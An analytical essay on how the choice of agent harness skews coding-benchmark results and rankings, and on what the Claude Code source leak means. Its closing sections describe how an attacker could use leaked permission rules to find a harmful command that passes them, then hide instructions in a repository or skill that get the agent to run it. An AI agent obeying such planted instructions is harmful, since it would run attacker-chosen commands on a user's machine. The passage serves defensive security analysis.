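Zhang and colleagues found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. The harness effect is real, at 8.5 to 13 points from minimal to full, but the ratio means little because they picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that differed on purpose. If reruns flip 6 to 13 percent of tasks, as Liu and Han found, chance alone would produce a variance between models of about 1.0 to 2.2, compared with the measured 2.4. The ratio is large partly because it divides by such a small number. Three of the six ranking changes they count also depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

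The case for disclosure does not depend on the ratio. Vats and Golev found only small differences in pass rate, but they also call a model's name an incomplete unit of comparison, because the pairing of model and harness determines cost, waiting time and how much supervision the developer has to provide.

The main objection to a locked harness is that it can understate the ability of a model it doesn't suit. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, although they endorse the design. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of tasks in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a locked bash-only harness would have put Mistral Medium 3.5 behind the largest Nemotron by 24 points on SWE-bench Verified, although Mistral led by about 3 points with the full set of tools.

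This causes a ranking error for someone choosing a model, but it is a worse problem for a safety evaluator, who needs to know what the model can do at its best. A factorial design, which tests every model in every harness, measures that better, but ten models in four harnesses make 40 evaluations, and METR needs at least a week or two for each. METR instead uses a few development tasks to pick a harness for each model, which is a reasonable compromise. Disclosing the harness is still necessary with any of these designs, though it doesn't stop a company from choosing a flattering harness for a leaderboard and a weak one for a safety test.

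### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked. A harness contains no model weights, so anyone who copied the code still had to pay for access to Claude or use another model.

The leak probably added little to what other models can do. People could already run them in Claude Code through a translation layer, and the source code of Codex and OpenCode was public. In Liu and Han's tests, a harness with one tool solved about as many tasks as Claude Code did. Competitors may have gained more, since they could read how Anthropic handles compaction, subagents and prompts instead of working it out themselves.

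The leak is a more serious concern for the permission system. An attacker who has the code can look for a harmful command that Claude Code's permission rules let through, then hide instructions in a repository or a skill that get the agent to run that command. Security researchers can search for the same gaps and report them, which is how open-source harnesses improve. Permission rules are more exposed to such attacks than a sandbox is, because a well-built sandbox limits the damage even when the attacker knows how it works.

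Developers can keep some parts of a harness on their own servers, as OpenAI does with Codex's system prompts and one form of compaction. But the tools and many of the permission checks run on the user's computer, where a determined attacker can study them even without a leak.
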